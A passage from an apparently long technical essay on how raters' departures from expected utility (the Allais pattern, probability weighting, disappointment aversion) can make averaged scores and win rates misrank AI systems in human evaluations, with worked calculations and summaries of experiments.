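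The test protects against error that depends on the difference in utility, but not against error that affects one pair more than the other. Raters may find pair two pointless, since both systems usually fail, and click at random. If they all did, 50% would choose the riskier system, and the rise from 35% in pair one would look like the Allais pattern. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could identify a preference in 93% of the pairs with a certain option and 86% of those without, which suggests that error can differ between such questions.

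The evaluator can add a question in which one system is clearly better, such as a system with 25% good and 75% failed answers against one with 20% good and 80% failed. If 5% of raters pick the worse system, about 10% are probably clicking at random. Random clicking at that rate would raise a true share of 35% only to 36.5%, so it couldn't account for a rise to 50%. After a small pilot, the evaluator can also adjust the quality of the excellent answers so that neither system wins almost every vote.

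Equal shares in the two pairs don't prove that raters rank by expected utility. Switches in opposite directions may cancel out, and some preferences that violate independence agree with it on these lotteries. Lim and Strzalecki suggest repeating the test with slightly different values. Asking the same raters about both pairs, several times each, would show who switches and how reliably. Earlier answers might then influence later ones, although *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* (Wilcox, 2024) found no significant influence of one choice on the next among 204 people choosing between lotteries. Putting other questions in between is still a sensible precaution.

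### Whether people stand by their answers

Savage changed his own answers after thinking about them, and researchers have tested whether other people do the same. In a 2022 study, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck explained several axioms in abstract terms and asked people whether they wanted each one to make choices for them. The sure-thing principle, which Savage had used to correct his answers, was one that 83% wanted to follow, but 75% of those people then violated it when choosing between lotteries. When those who had violated it saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and about half did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck still concluded that violations are mostly mistakes.

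In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed this design because they thought it might favour the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented the standard axioms next to implausible ones, which could have made the standard ones look better. They had also let people revise their choices only if they had endorsed an axiom and then violated it. Herweg and colleagues left out the implausible axioms, called the others "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit all their choices. They also used lotteries in which wanting to avoid regret might be a good reason to violate an axiom.

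They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it. They counted it as intentional if she kept violating the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional. Almost half of the subjects were clear enough to classify, and these fell into three groups:

| Subjects who could be classified | Share |
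|---|---|
| Never violated an axiom | 24% |
| Violated axioms only by mistake | 24% |
| Intentionally violated at least one axiom | 52% |

The last group is only about a quarter of all subjects, and the violations cover four axioms. The axiom closest to independence is branch independence, which requires that changing an outcome shared by two lotteries does not change which one a person prefers. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance. This suggests that people can recognize a plain error, and that many don't see their violations of independence as errors.

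Another approach is to show people arguments against their choices. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did this with 29 people who had answered an Allais problem, and most of the violations of the sure-thing principle persisted. The choices were imaginary and the sample was small, so economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. People who had violated the principle read an argument for Savage's position, those who had followed it read one for Allais's, and everyone then chose again.

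| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with expected utility | 87 | 86 |
| Allais or reverse pattern | 60 | 61 |

The total number of violators hardly changed, but many people switched groups. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 violators to become consistent, while 33 of the 87 consistent people became violators. Before the arguments, the Allais and reverse patterns were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people gave the Allais answers and only 11 gave the reverse ones. Nobody had read an argument for the reverse pattern, which may partly explain why it became so rare.

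If the researchers had shown only Savage's argument, and only to the violators, more than half of the violators would have changed their minds, and the researchers might have concluded that violations are mistakes. An evaluator who asks only inconsistent raters to reconsider would run the same risk. It is fairer to show every rater both arguments, in random order, together with her own two answers, and let her keep or change either one.

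The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task where doing so is objectively worse. The methods identified different risky choices as improvable. If a rater misread 5% as 50%, she has clearly made a mistake, and correcting her helps her get what she wants, but the evaluator has no such reason to correct a rater who understands the percentages, has read both arguments and still prefers a different system in each pair.

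If the evaluation is meant to represent that rater's preferences, the evaluator should respect both answers, even though no set of scores for single outputs can reproduce them. The evaluator may still rank systems by average score for another purpose, such as minimizing expected losses from failures over many requests, but must then justify the average by that purpose and not present it as what the raters prefer.

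## Where the departure can enter a human evaluation

If raters don't rank lotteries by expected utility, an averaged score can mislead in two ways. A rater's score for an output may not match what the output is worth to her. Or her scores may be accurate, but she may not prefer the system with the higher average. Clearer instructions or a better scale can help with the first problem but not the second.

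Which of these can happen depends on what the rater sees, and especially on whether she is judging something uncertain.

| What the rater sees | Does she face a lottery? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One finished output | No | The inference to systems |
| Two finished outputs | No | The inference, and the win rate ignores how bad a loss is |
| A batch from each system | Yes, with chances she has to guess | Rare failures get too little weight, or too much if she happens to see one |
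| A written failure rate | Yes, with stated chances | The Allais pattern or its reverse, directly in her answer |
| An output that carries risk | Yes, inside the output | The score itself |

### Single outputs

A rater who scores a finished translation is judging a text she can see rather than a lottery. If the evaluator hides the system's name, she doesn't know how often that system fails, so her attitude to a 1% risk of failure can't affect her score, and the Allais pattern doesn't distort it.

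The inference can still fail. In the hospital example, even if staff score every answer exactly as they value it, the uneven system could get the higher average although the hospital wants the steady one. Closer study of the scores wouldn't reveal the problem. Each score depends only on the text of the answer, so raters with Allais preferences could give the same scores as raters who maximize expected utility.

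Risk can affect the scores if the rater knows which outputs come from the same system. After one bad failure, she may be more suspicious of that system's later answers and mark them down. Hiding the systems' names and shuffling the outputs prevents most of this.

### Pairs of outputs and win rates

Choosing between two finished outputs doesn't involve a lottery either, so each choice can be accurate. But a win rate counts every loss equally, whether the losing answer was dangerous or only slightly clumsy, so a sensible buyer might reject a system that wins most pairs. This needn't involve the Allais pattern, because a buyer who maximizes expected utility will also reject the system if its dangerous answers are bad enough.

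Win rates also have a problem that averages don't. They can violate independence by themselves, whatever the raters' preferences. Recall system X, whose answers all score 80, and system Y, which wins 80% of pairs because it scores 98 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Now put each system behind its own router, which sends three quarters of requests, chosen at random, to a third system whose answers always score 50. If we draw one answer from each set-up:

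- Y's set-up wins 20% of pairs, whenever it gives a 98-point answer.
- X's set-up wins 23.75%, either with an 80-point answer or because Y fails.
- The other 56.25% are ties between two 50-point answers.

X's set-up now wins more often, even though we mixed both systems with the same third system in the same proportion. A win rate against one fixed reference system avoids this problem because it is an ordinary average, in which each output's score is its chance of beating an output from the reference system.

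The result also depends on how the evaluator pairs the outputs. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common. System A scores 50, 70 and 90 on them, and system B scores 70, 90 and 50. Both systems have the same chance of each score, and therefore the same average, but B wins on two of the three kinds of prompt. If the evaluator ignored the prompts and paired outputs at random, neither system would have an advantage.

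People's choices between lotteries can also depend on how the lotteries' outcomes are paired. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people choices that provoke both versions of the Allais paradox and varied which outcomes of the two lotteries occurred together. They found that both probability weighting and the pairing influenced people's choices. A rater choosing between two systems may therefore answer differently if she sees them fail on the same prompts than if she sees each fail where the other succeeds.

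### A batch of outputs from each system

A rater who reads several outputs from each system before choosing between the systems faces a lottery, but she must estimate the chances from a small sample. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and each rater reads five of its outputs. About 95% of raters will see no failure and may judge the system as if it never failed. The other 5% will see at least one failure in five outputs, a rate of 20% or more.

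Raters still see failures in 1% of outputs on average, so if they score each output, the mean counts rare failures in full. A majority vote between systems doesn't, because nearly all the voters have seen no failures in their batch. A rater would have to read 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied how people choose when they learn chances from samples. 100 students at the Technion in Israel each answered three of six choices between lotteries. Half the students read the chances. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each click showed one random outcome of the lottery behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a lottery to play for money.

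Two of the six problems had the same chances as Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem, with prizes of 3 and 4 points, each worth 2 cents. The table shows the percentage who chose the riskier option:

| | Read the chances | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for certain | 36 | 88 |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64 | 44 |

Students who read the chances chose the riskier option more often in the second choice than in the first, as in the Allais pattern, while those who sampled chose it less often. Each figure comes from only 25 students, so the difference between 64% and 44% could be due to chance. But over the six problems the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction we would expect if those who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight.

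Small samples explain much of this. Students clicked a median of only 15 times per problem, and on average 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option with that outcome 92% of the time, compared with 50% for students who had seen it at least as often as expected.

The effect was smaller in later research. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between reading and sampling was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and much smaller when both were risky. Most comparisons of AI systems are between two risky options, since both systems sometimes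 fail. In 36% of trials, people missed at least one possible outcome. Some gap remained even when the frequencies people saw were close to the true probabilities, so small samples don't fully explain it.

People in these experiments decided when to stop sampling, whereas an evaluator usually gives raters a fixed batch. This could make the order of the outputs matter less. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of choices and the first half only 59%, but Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes had extra influence only when people controlled when to stop. Randomizing the order is still an easy precaution.

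Raters may also overestimate how much they can learn from a small batch. When Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showed participants one image from each of two image generators, the participants were surprisingly certain which generator was better. The researchers suspect that participants didn't imagine how much the quality of one system's images could vary.

Even a rater who sees a failure may dismiss it. Sarma, Hedayati and colleagues (2025) found that people shown sets of forecasts gave extra weight to the worst one when the forecasts were evenly spread. When most forecasts clustered near one end of the range, people sometimes discounted the outlier. If raters treat outputs similarly, they might dismiss one terrible answer among nineteen good ones as a fluke.

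### A written failure rate

An evaluator who has tested a system on thousands of prompts can tell raters that it fails 1% of the time. Most researchers who study the Allais paradox also tell participants the probabilities, so their findings apply most directly here. Raters may put extra value on a guarantee, avoid any chance of a useless output, or show the reverse pattern. In each case, the rater's own answer departs from expected utility.

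Probability weighting gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use a standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They set γ to 0.71, a value that other researchers had estimated for people in the United States. The formula then gives a stated probability of 1% a weight of about 3.6%. Cutting a failure rate from 1% to zero, which guarantees no failures, therefore removes about 3.6 percentage points of weight. That is more than five times the roughly 0.65 points removed by cutting the rate from 51% to 50%.

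People tend to give rare failures too much weight when they read about them and too little when they sample. Showing raters both a batch and a written failure rate may not cancel these errors. In experiments that the psychologist Ben Newell reported, people overestimated how likely rare events were, yet chose as if those events were less likely than they were, even when they had accurate descriptions of how often the events occurred. So a rater's estimate of the failure rate may be a poor guide to how much weight she gives failures when she chooses.

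### Outputs that carry their own risk

Some finished outputs have uncertain consequences, so a rater who scores one is judging a lottery. Her reaction to risk can then distort the score of that single output.

For example, suppose a chatbot recommends that a parent vaccinate a child against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Hertwig and colleagues cite official figures of high fever in up to one in 1,000 children and seizures in about one in 14,000. A parent who reads these figures may give the seizures too much weight, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure may give them too little. The two could score the same answer differently even if they agree on the facts and on how bad a seizure is.

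Averaging can then treat identical risks differently, depending on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose system P recommends the same treatment to everyone, and it helps 99% of patients and harms 1%. System Q recommends a safe, effective treatment to 99% of patients and a harmful one to the other 1%. A patient has a 1% chance of harm with either system. If a rater scores help as 100 and harm as 0, and weights a 99% chance as about 95%, as the formula predicts, she would give each of P's answers about 95. She would give Q's answers 100 or 0, for an average of 99. Q therefore scores higher, although its harmful advice is arguably worse because someone could have caught it.

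An agent's plan raises a similar difficulty, because a rater who reads a plan for moving a company's database has to imagine what will happen when the agent carries it out. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge unfinished reasoning this way, mentally continuing it to a likely result and comparing that result with what the system could have done instead. The same step may seem better or worse than an alternative depending on whether the rater expects things to go well. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research and show that a training method based on this idea improves language models, which is only indirect evidence about how raters think.

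The evaluator could run the plan and have the rater score the result. The rater would then be scoring an outcome instead of a lottery, but a reckless plan that happened to work would score well. The evaluator would need to run each plan several times to find out how often it fails.

Probability forecasts state a risk outright, and Nizri and colleagues tested whether changing the stated numbers could compensate for the way people weight them. They adjusted the numbers by approximately reversing the weighting formula. Since people treat a stated 90% as about 79%, an exact correction would display a 79% chance of rain as 90%, and a 17% chance as 10%.

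In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Each person saw 20 cases from one of five versions of the system and rated their trust in it. Calibration, which adjusts forecasts so that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, made little difference to how closely people's actions followed the forecasts. Adding the correction to calibrated forecasts made the actions follow them significantly more closely in both experiments. People gave the lowest trust ratings to a control version whose forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes. They didn't report trusting any of the other versions more than the rest, so an evaluator who relied on trust ratings would have missed the correction's effect on what people did.

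The result doesn't show that people made better decisions. The correction pushes the displayed numbers towards 0% and 100%, and this wider spread could by itself make people's actions follow the forecasts more closely. People may also respond weakly to probabilities because they find the decision hard, as *Cognitive uncertainty* argues. If so, making the decision easier would be better than changing the numbers. When the correction displays a 17% chance of rain as 10%, anyone who takes the number literally will underestimate the chance of rain.

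### Systems whose errors vary

People sometimes prefer the less predictable system, although the Allais pattern often reflects a preference for certainty. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants. Other things being equal, people preferred forecasting methods whose performance varied more. They chose the method that seemed most likely to give a near-perfect answer.

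In one of these experiments, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, participants could use either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. The harder the outcome was to predict, the more often they chose their own, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

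Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose the penalty for an error is its square root. A model that is always off by 4 degrees has a penalty of 2. A model that is exactly right half the time and off by 8 degrees the other half has the same average error, but its average penalty is about 1.41. Someone with this penalty prefers the second model, while an evaluator who averages squared errors prefers the first, because its average is 16 and the second model's is 32.

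*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports behaviour that fits this explanation in 16 further studies. For example, people tended to predict the most likely outcome, which gives the best chance of being exactly right, even when predicting the mean would have given smaller squared errors.

None of this requires violating independence, because a person who minimizes her expected penalty is maximizing expected utility with a curved utility function. If she scores each forecast once the outcome is known and her scores reflect that curve, ranking the models by their average score will match her own ranking. The evaluator's mistake is to average errors in degrees. The preference for variable performance may also be weaker where large errors do serious harm, as with drug doses.

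People's reactions to errors also depend on who made them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They were more likely to avoid the algorithm after watching it perform, even if it had beaten the human. But in the two experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the effect disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller or the human's became larger.

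These findings are mostly about what people infer from a mistake. Participants in the Allais experiments know the exact chances, so they don't have to infer them. A rater who abandons a system after one failure may have concluded that it will fail often. She could be wrong about that and still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. If the evaluation includes human outputs, hiding which ones they are at least ensures that she judges similar mistakes alike.

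### Repeated use

People rarely use an AI system just once. If a system fails independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Doubling the failure rate has very different effects depending on the number of uses:

| Uses | Chance of a failure at a 1% rate | Chance of a failure at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% |
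| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A company that mainly wants to avoid any failure has the strongest reason to prefer the safer system somewhere in the middle of this table. After 500 uses, both systems will almost certainly have failed.

Other buyers care about the total value of all the answers, and the more they use a system, the closer their preferences come to ranking systems by average score. X's average is only 1.6 points higher than Y's, so over 100 uses Y still has a 36% chance of a higher total. Over 10,000 uses, that chance is about one in 50,000. The buyer is then choosing between two nearly guaranteed totals, and even someone with Allais preferences has little reason to choose the lower one.

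This works only if failures are largely independent. If a software update makes Y fail on every request for a week, or if thousands of customers rely on one piece of faulty code that Y wrote, the failures happen together and don't average out. It also requires that no single failure can end the series, because a firm bankrupted by one disastrous answer can't make up the loss on later ones.

Using the system many times brings the total close to its expected value, measured in whatever the buyer cares about, but it doesn't correct inaccurate scores. If the rating scale understates how bad offensive answers are for her, more uses only make the harm more certain.

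A hospital that answers 10,000 patients with an AI system can judge it by its total results, but each patient may receive only one answer. A patient who would give up a lot for a guarantee gains nothing when the hospital's results average out. Whether the average is the right guide therefore depends on whether the evaluation is meant to represent the hospital's preferences or the patients'.

Repeated use also changes how people learn about the risk. In *Allais from Experience*, Harman and Gonzalez (2015) gave 100 people Allais's choices with imaginary prizes of 1,000 and 5,000. When they read the chances, 58% took the certain 1,000 in the first choice, but only 11% took the safer option in the second. The same people made each choice 100 times by clicking one of two unmarked buttons and seeing what they won. They clicked the safer option 41% of the time in the first choice and 43% in the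 second, so the average Allais effect disappeared.

Individual differences remained. Of all 199 participants, including a second group of 99 who received no performance bonus, 44% mostly chose the safer option in one problem and the riskier one in the other. Some of these switches must be noise, since choosing an option 51 times out of 100 was enough to count as preferring it. Only 87 participants ever saw the riskier option in the first problem pay nothing, so for the rest, a 1% risk of getting nothing looked the same as no risk.

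Someone who reads about a 1% failure rate before using a system may therefore be more cautious than someone who has used it 50 times without trouble. An evaluator who wants to know which system people would choose should decide which of these two kinds of user she means, and tell raters how many answers their choice will cover.

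## Calculating whether a ranking would reverse

An evaluator who knows how often two systems produce each level of quality can calculate whether a rater who violates independence would rank them differently from their average scores. The calculation requires a model of the rater's preferences. The best-known model is rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It keeps a utility for each outcome but replaces the probabilities with decision weights, which depend on how each outcome ranks among the others.

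### Rank-dependent utility

Let the outcomes o₁ to oₙ run from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. We find the decision weight of each outcome in three steps:

1. Add up the probabilities of that outcome and all better ones. This is the chance of doing at least that well.
2. Apply a weighting function w to this chance. The function rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1.
3. Subtract the weighted chance of doing better still.

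In symbols, the decision weight is

πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ),

and the value of the lottery is V = Σ πᵢ u(oᵢ). The weights always add up to 1. If w(p) = p, they are just the probabilities, and V is the expected utility.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used the same weighting function that we applied to stated failure rates:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

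They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money, and estimated γ for each student. The median for gains was 0.61. With this value, the best and worst outcomes get more weight than in an ordinary average, and those in the middle get less. In a set of 100 outputs, an ordinary average gives each output a weight of 1%. With γ at 0.61, the best output gets 5.5%, the worst gets 8.8%, and one in the middle gets about 0.5%.

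The ranking step is needed because weighting the probability of each outcome separately, as in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory, can make a worse lottery look better, as Sarver's lecture slides *Responses to Puzzles* (2024) show. Suppose one system gives an 80-point answer 10% of the time, another gives an 80-point answer 5% of the time and a 79-point answer 5% of the time, and both otherwise fail. The second system is slightly worse. But w(0.10) is 0.186 and w(0.05) is 0.132, so separate weighting makes the first system worth 0.186 × 80 = 14.9 and the second worth 0.132 × (80 + 79) = 20.9. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 often differ by such small amounts, so an evaluator should always weight cumulative probabilities.

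### A worked reversal

Take the steady and uneven systems from the hospital example, with utilities of 0 for a failed answer, 80 for a good one and 100 for an excellent one. The steady system always gives good answers, so it is worth 80 with or without weighting. The calculation for the uneven system is:

| Answer | Probability | Chance of this or better | Weighted chance | Decision weight | Weight × utility |
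|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 18.6 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.725 | 58.0 |
| Failed | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.088 | 0 |

The total is 76.7, so a rater with these weights prefers the steady system. The uneven system's average is 0.10 × 100 + 0.89 × 80 = 81.2, so it ranks first when scores are averaged.

If the 89% chance of a good answer that the systems share becomes an 89% chance of failure, the steady system gives a good answer 11% of the time, and w(0.11) is 0.195.

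| | Average | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, shared 89% good | 80 | 80 |
| Uneven, shared 89% good | 81.2 | 76.7 |
| Steady, shared 89% failed | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| Uneven, shared 89% failed | 10.0 | 18.6 |

Both methods now prefer the uneven system. The rater has made the Allais choices, and the average agrees with only one of them.

The steady system's advantage is one extra percentage point of usable answers. Raising the chance of a usable answer from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the weighted chance, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009, about a tenth as much.

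### When the average and the weighted value disagree

The reversal depends on how much a good answer is worth. Let its utility be g, and keep 0 for a failure and 100 for an excellent answer. In the original comparison, the average prefers the uneven system if

10 + 0.89g > g, which means g < 90.9.

The weighted value prefers the steady system if

g > 18.63 + 0.7253g, which means g > 67.8.

So the two methods rank the systems differently if a good answer is worth between about 68 and 91. Below that range, excellent answers are so much better than good ones that the less steady system ranks higher under both methods, despite its failures. Above it, excellent answers add so little that the steady system ranks higher under both.

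The Allais choices require a slightly different range. Gneezy and colleagues derive the general condition for rank-dependent utility, and with these weights g must be between 67.8 and 95.4. If g is between 90.9 and 95.4, the steady system has the higher average, which matches the rater's preference in the original comparison but not after failures replace the shared good answers.

For other systems, let e be the uneven system's rate of excellent answers and f its rate of failures. The average and the weighted value disagree when g/100 is between

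w(e) / [w(e) + 1 − w(1 − f)] and e / (e + f).

With excellent answers fixed at 10%, the range moves down as failures become more common:

| Failure rate | The methods disagree if a good answer is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88.8 to 99.0 |
| 1% | 67.8 to 90.9 |
| 2% | 59.1 to 83.3 |
| 5% | 47.4 to 66.7 |
| 10% | 39.3 to 50.0 |

If a good answer is worth 80, the two methods rank the systems differently only when the failure rate is between about 0.3% and 2.5%. Both rank the uneven system first below that range and the steady one first above it.

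The range also narrows as γ approaches 1, where the weights equal the probabilities. This table uses a failure rate of 1% again:

| γ | Value of the uneven system if a good answer is worth 80 | The methods disagree if a good answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.3 | 53.7 to 90.9 |
| 0.61 | 76.7 | 67.8 to 90.9 |
| 0.71 | 79.4 | 77.2 to 90.9 |
| 0.8 | 80.6 | 83.4 to 90.9 |
| 1 | 81.2 | no value |

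If a good answer is worth 80, the ranking stops reversing when γ rises to about 0.75. That is not far from Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61, so the example is less robust than the 4.5-point gap between 81.2 and 76.7 might suggest.

### When no reversal can occur

The weighted value has another form that makes the safe cases easy to recognize. In the example,

V = 80 × w(chance of at least a good answer) + 20 × w(chance of an excellent answer).

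The average is the same sum without the w. If one system dominates the other, meaning it has at least as high a chance of reaching every quality level, each term is at least as large for that system. This holds for any rising weighting function and any utilities that put the outputs in the right order, so weighting can't reverse the ranking. For example, a system with 5% excellent and 95% good answers beats the steady system under every version of the formula.

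A reversal requires at least three levels of quality. If raters only mark outputs as pass or fail, the system with the higher pass rate dominates, so every weighting function ranks the systems in the same order as the average does. Pass-or-fail marks may, however, hide differences that matter to users.

This guarantee covers the model and not every real rater. In the budget experiment by Dembo and colleagues, no subject respected dominance perfectly.

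Second-order dominance is weaker and doesn't give the same protection. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compared models by both kinds of dominance. One system dominates another in the second order if its worst outputs are at least as good on average, whether we take the worst 1%, the worst half or any other share. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and dislikes risk then prefers it, but a rater who weights probabilities may not. Suppose a good answer is worth 92 and failures have replaced the shared 89%. The steady system dominates in the second order and has the higher average, 10.1 against 10. But its weighted value is lower, 18.0 against 18.6, because the rater puts extra weight on the small chance of the best answer.

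"Almost" dominating isn't enough either. Nitsure and colleagues measure how far one system is from dominating another by squaring the gap between their scores at each percentile, and finding what share of the total comes from percentiles where the supposedly better system is behind. In the worked example, the steady system is behind by 20 points in the top 10% of outputs and ahead by 80 points in the bottom 1%. The share is therefore

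(0.10 × 20²) / (0.10 × 20² + 0.01 × 80²) = 40/104, or 38%.

For two systems, the relative test ranks first the one whose share is below half. That is the steady system, although the uneven system still has the better average.

### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman's full model, cumulative prospect theory, also treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and applies rank-dependent weights to the gains and losses separately. Using their median estimates, it values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25x^0.88, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The median γ for losses was 0.69.

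The worked example treated a failure as the zero point, which makes every other answer a gain. A user who is used to the steady system might take a good answer as her reference point instead. An excellent answer is then a gain of 20, and a failure is a loss of 80. The steady system is worth 0, and the uneven one is worth

0.186 × 20^0.88 − 2.25 × 0.040 × 80^0.88 = −1.6.

She prefers the steady system, as before. The uneven system would be worth +0.3 with unweighted probabilities, so her dislike of losses alone isn't enough to change the ranking here. As Sarver points out, if the reference point stays fixed, the value function is an ordinary utility function and can't explain the Allais choices without probability weighting.

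### Disappointment aversion

Disappointment aversion can produce a similar reversal. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, sets the extra weight with a single number, β, so that disappointing outcomes count 1 + β times as much as the rest. Sarver gives a formula for the value v:

v = [Σ u(o)p(o) over better outcomes + (1 + β) Σ u(o)p(o) over disappointing ones] / [1 + β × chance of disappointment].

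Which outcomes disappoint depends on v, so we have to guess them, calculate v, and check the guess.

Suppose disappointing outcomes count three times as much as others, so that β = 2. If only failures disappoint, the uneven system is worth 81.2/1.02 = 79.6. Good answers are worth 80, which is more than this, so the assumption that only failures disappoint holds, and the steady system ranks higher. After failures replace the shared 89%, the steady system is worth 8.8/2.78 = 3.2 and the uneven one 10/2.8 = 3.6, so the ranking reverses as it does in the Allais paradox.

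If disappointing outcomes count only double, the same guess gives 81.2/1.01 = 80.4. This is above 80, so the guess was wrong, and good answers must also count as disappointing. The correct value is (10 + 2 × 71.2)/1.9 = 80.2, so the uneven system ranks higher. The ranking reverses only if β is above 1.5.

When β is positive and one of the original options is certain, people can switch in only one direction. Someone who prefers the uneven system can't switch to the system that always gives good answers when both are mixed with the same third system. The model therefore can't produce the reverse pattern that Jain and Nielsen found in the laboratory.

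### Weighting that neglects rare events

Raters who learn about failures from a batch of outputs may give rare failures too little weight. However, *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* found that, on average, people still gave rare events extra weight after sampling.

We can represent neglect with another common weighting function, named after the economist Drazen Prelec:

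w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^θ).

If θ is below 1, this function gives rare extreme outcomes extra weight, as Tversky and Kahneman's does. According to *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026), the curve becomes S-shaped when θ is above 1, and rare extremes get too little weight. With an invented value of θ = 1.5, a 1% chance of failure gets a weight of only 0.1%.

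The next table gives the value of the uneven system under each model. The steady system is worth 80 in the first column of figures and 95 in the second.

| Model | Good answer worth 80 | Good answer worth 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.2 | 94.6 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's weights, γ = 0.61 | 76.7 | 87.5 |
| Disappointment aversion, β = 2 | 79.6 | 92.7 |
| Neglect of rare events, θ = 1.5 | 80.5 | 95.1 |

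A rater who gives failures extra weight chooses the steady system when a good answer is worth 80, even though the uneven system has the higher average. When a good answer is worth 95, the steady system has the higher average, but a rater who neglects failures chooses the uneven one. If failures then replace the shared 89%, the steady system is worth 3.6 to that rater and the uneven one 3.0, so the rater switches to the steady system, which is the reverse of the Allais pattern.

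An evaluator therefore can't correct an average by always raising the steadier system's score. She would have to know which way her raters depart from expected utility.

### How far to trust the numbers

The value 0.61 comes from a small group of students judging gambles over money. Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but the worked example depends on its values one percentage point from 0% or 100%. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) reports that researchers have not measured the weights for probabilities below 1%. The 0.1% row in the table of failure rates is therefore an extrapolation.

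Combining many studies still leaves it unclear whether the ranking in the worked example would reverse. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. The average sensitivity to probability, which corresponds roughly to γ, was 0.68, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.55 to 0.83. Tversky and Kahneman's formula reverses the ranking when γ is 0.55 but not when it is 0.83. The characteristics of the studies explained only 21.5% of the variation.

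The choice of formula can also decide the result. With the average of 0.68, Tversky and Kahneman's formula makes the uneven system worth 78.8, so the steady one wins. Imai and colleagues mainly use a different formula,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

with an average δ of 0.98. This makes the uneven system worth 80.2, so it wins narrowly. Most of the gap between 78.8 and 80.2 comes from a small difference near certainty: the first formula turns a 99% chance of a usable answer into 94.2%, and the second turns it into 95.7%.

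Estimates of sensitivity also vary with how researchers ask. Studies that used lists of sure sums, as Tversky and Kahneman did, found a sensitivity about 0.17 lower than studies that used single choices between two options. Adding 0.17 to 0.61 gives 0.78, which is high enough to prevent the reversal. Studies with rewards other than money found a sensitivity about 0.15 lower than studies with real money, which would make a reversal more likely, but over 90% of the estimates involved money. Imai and colleagues caution against treating such differences as causal. They also cite an experiment in which the usual insensitivity disappeared when people saw samples from options whose chances they already knew.

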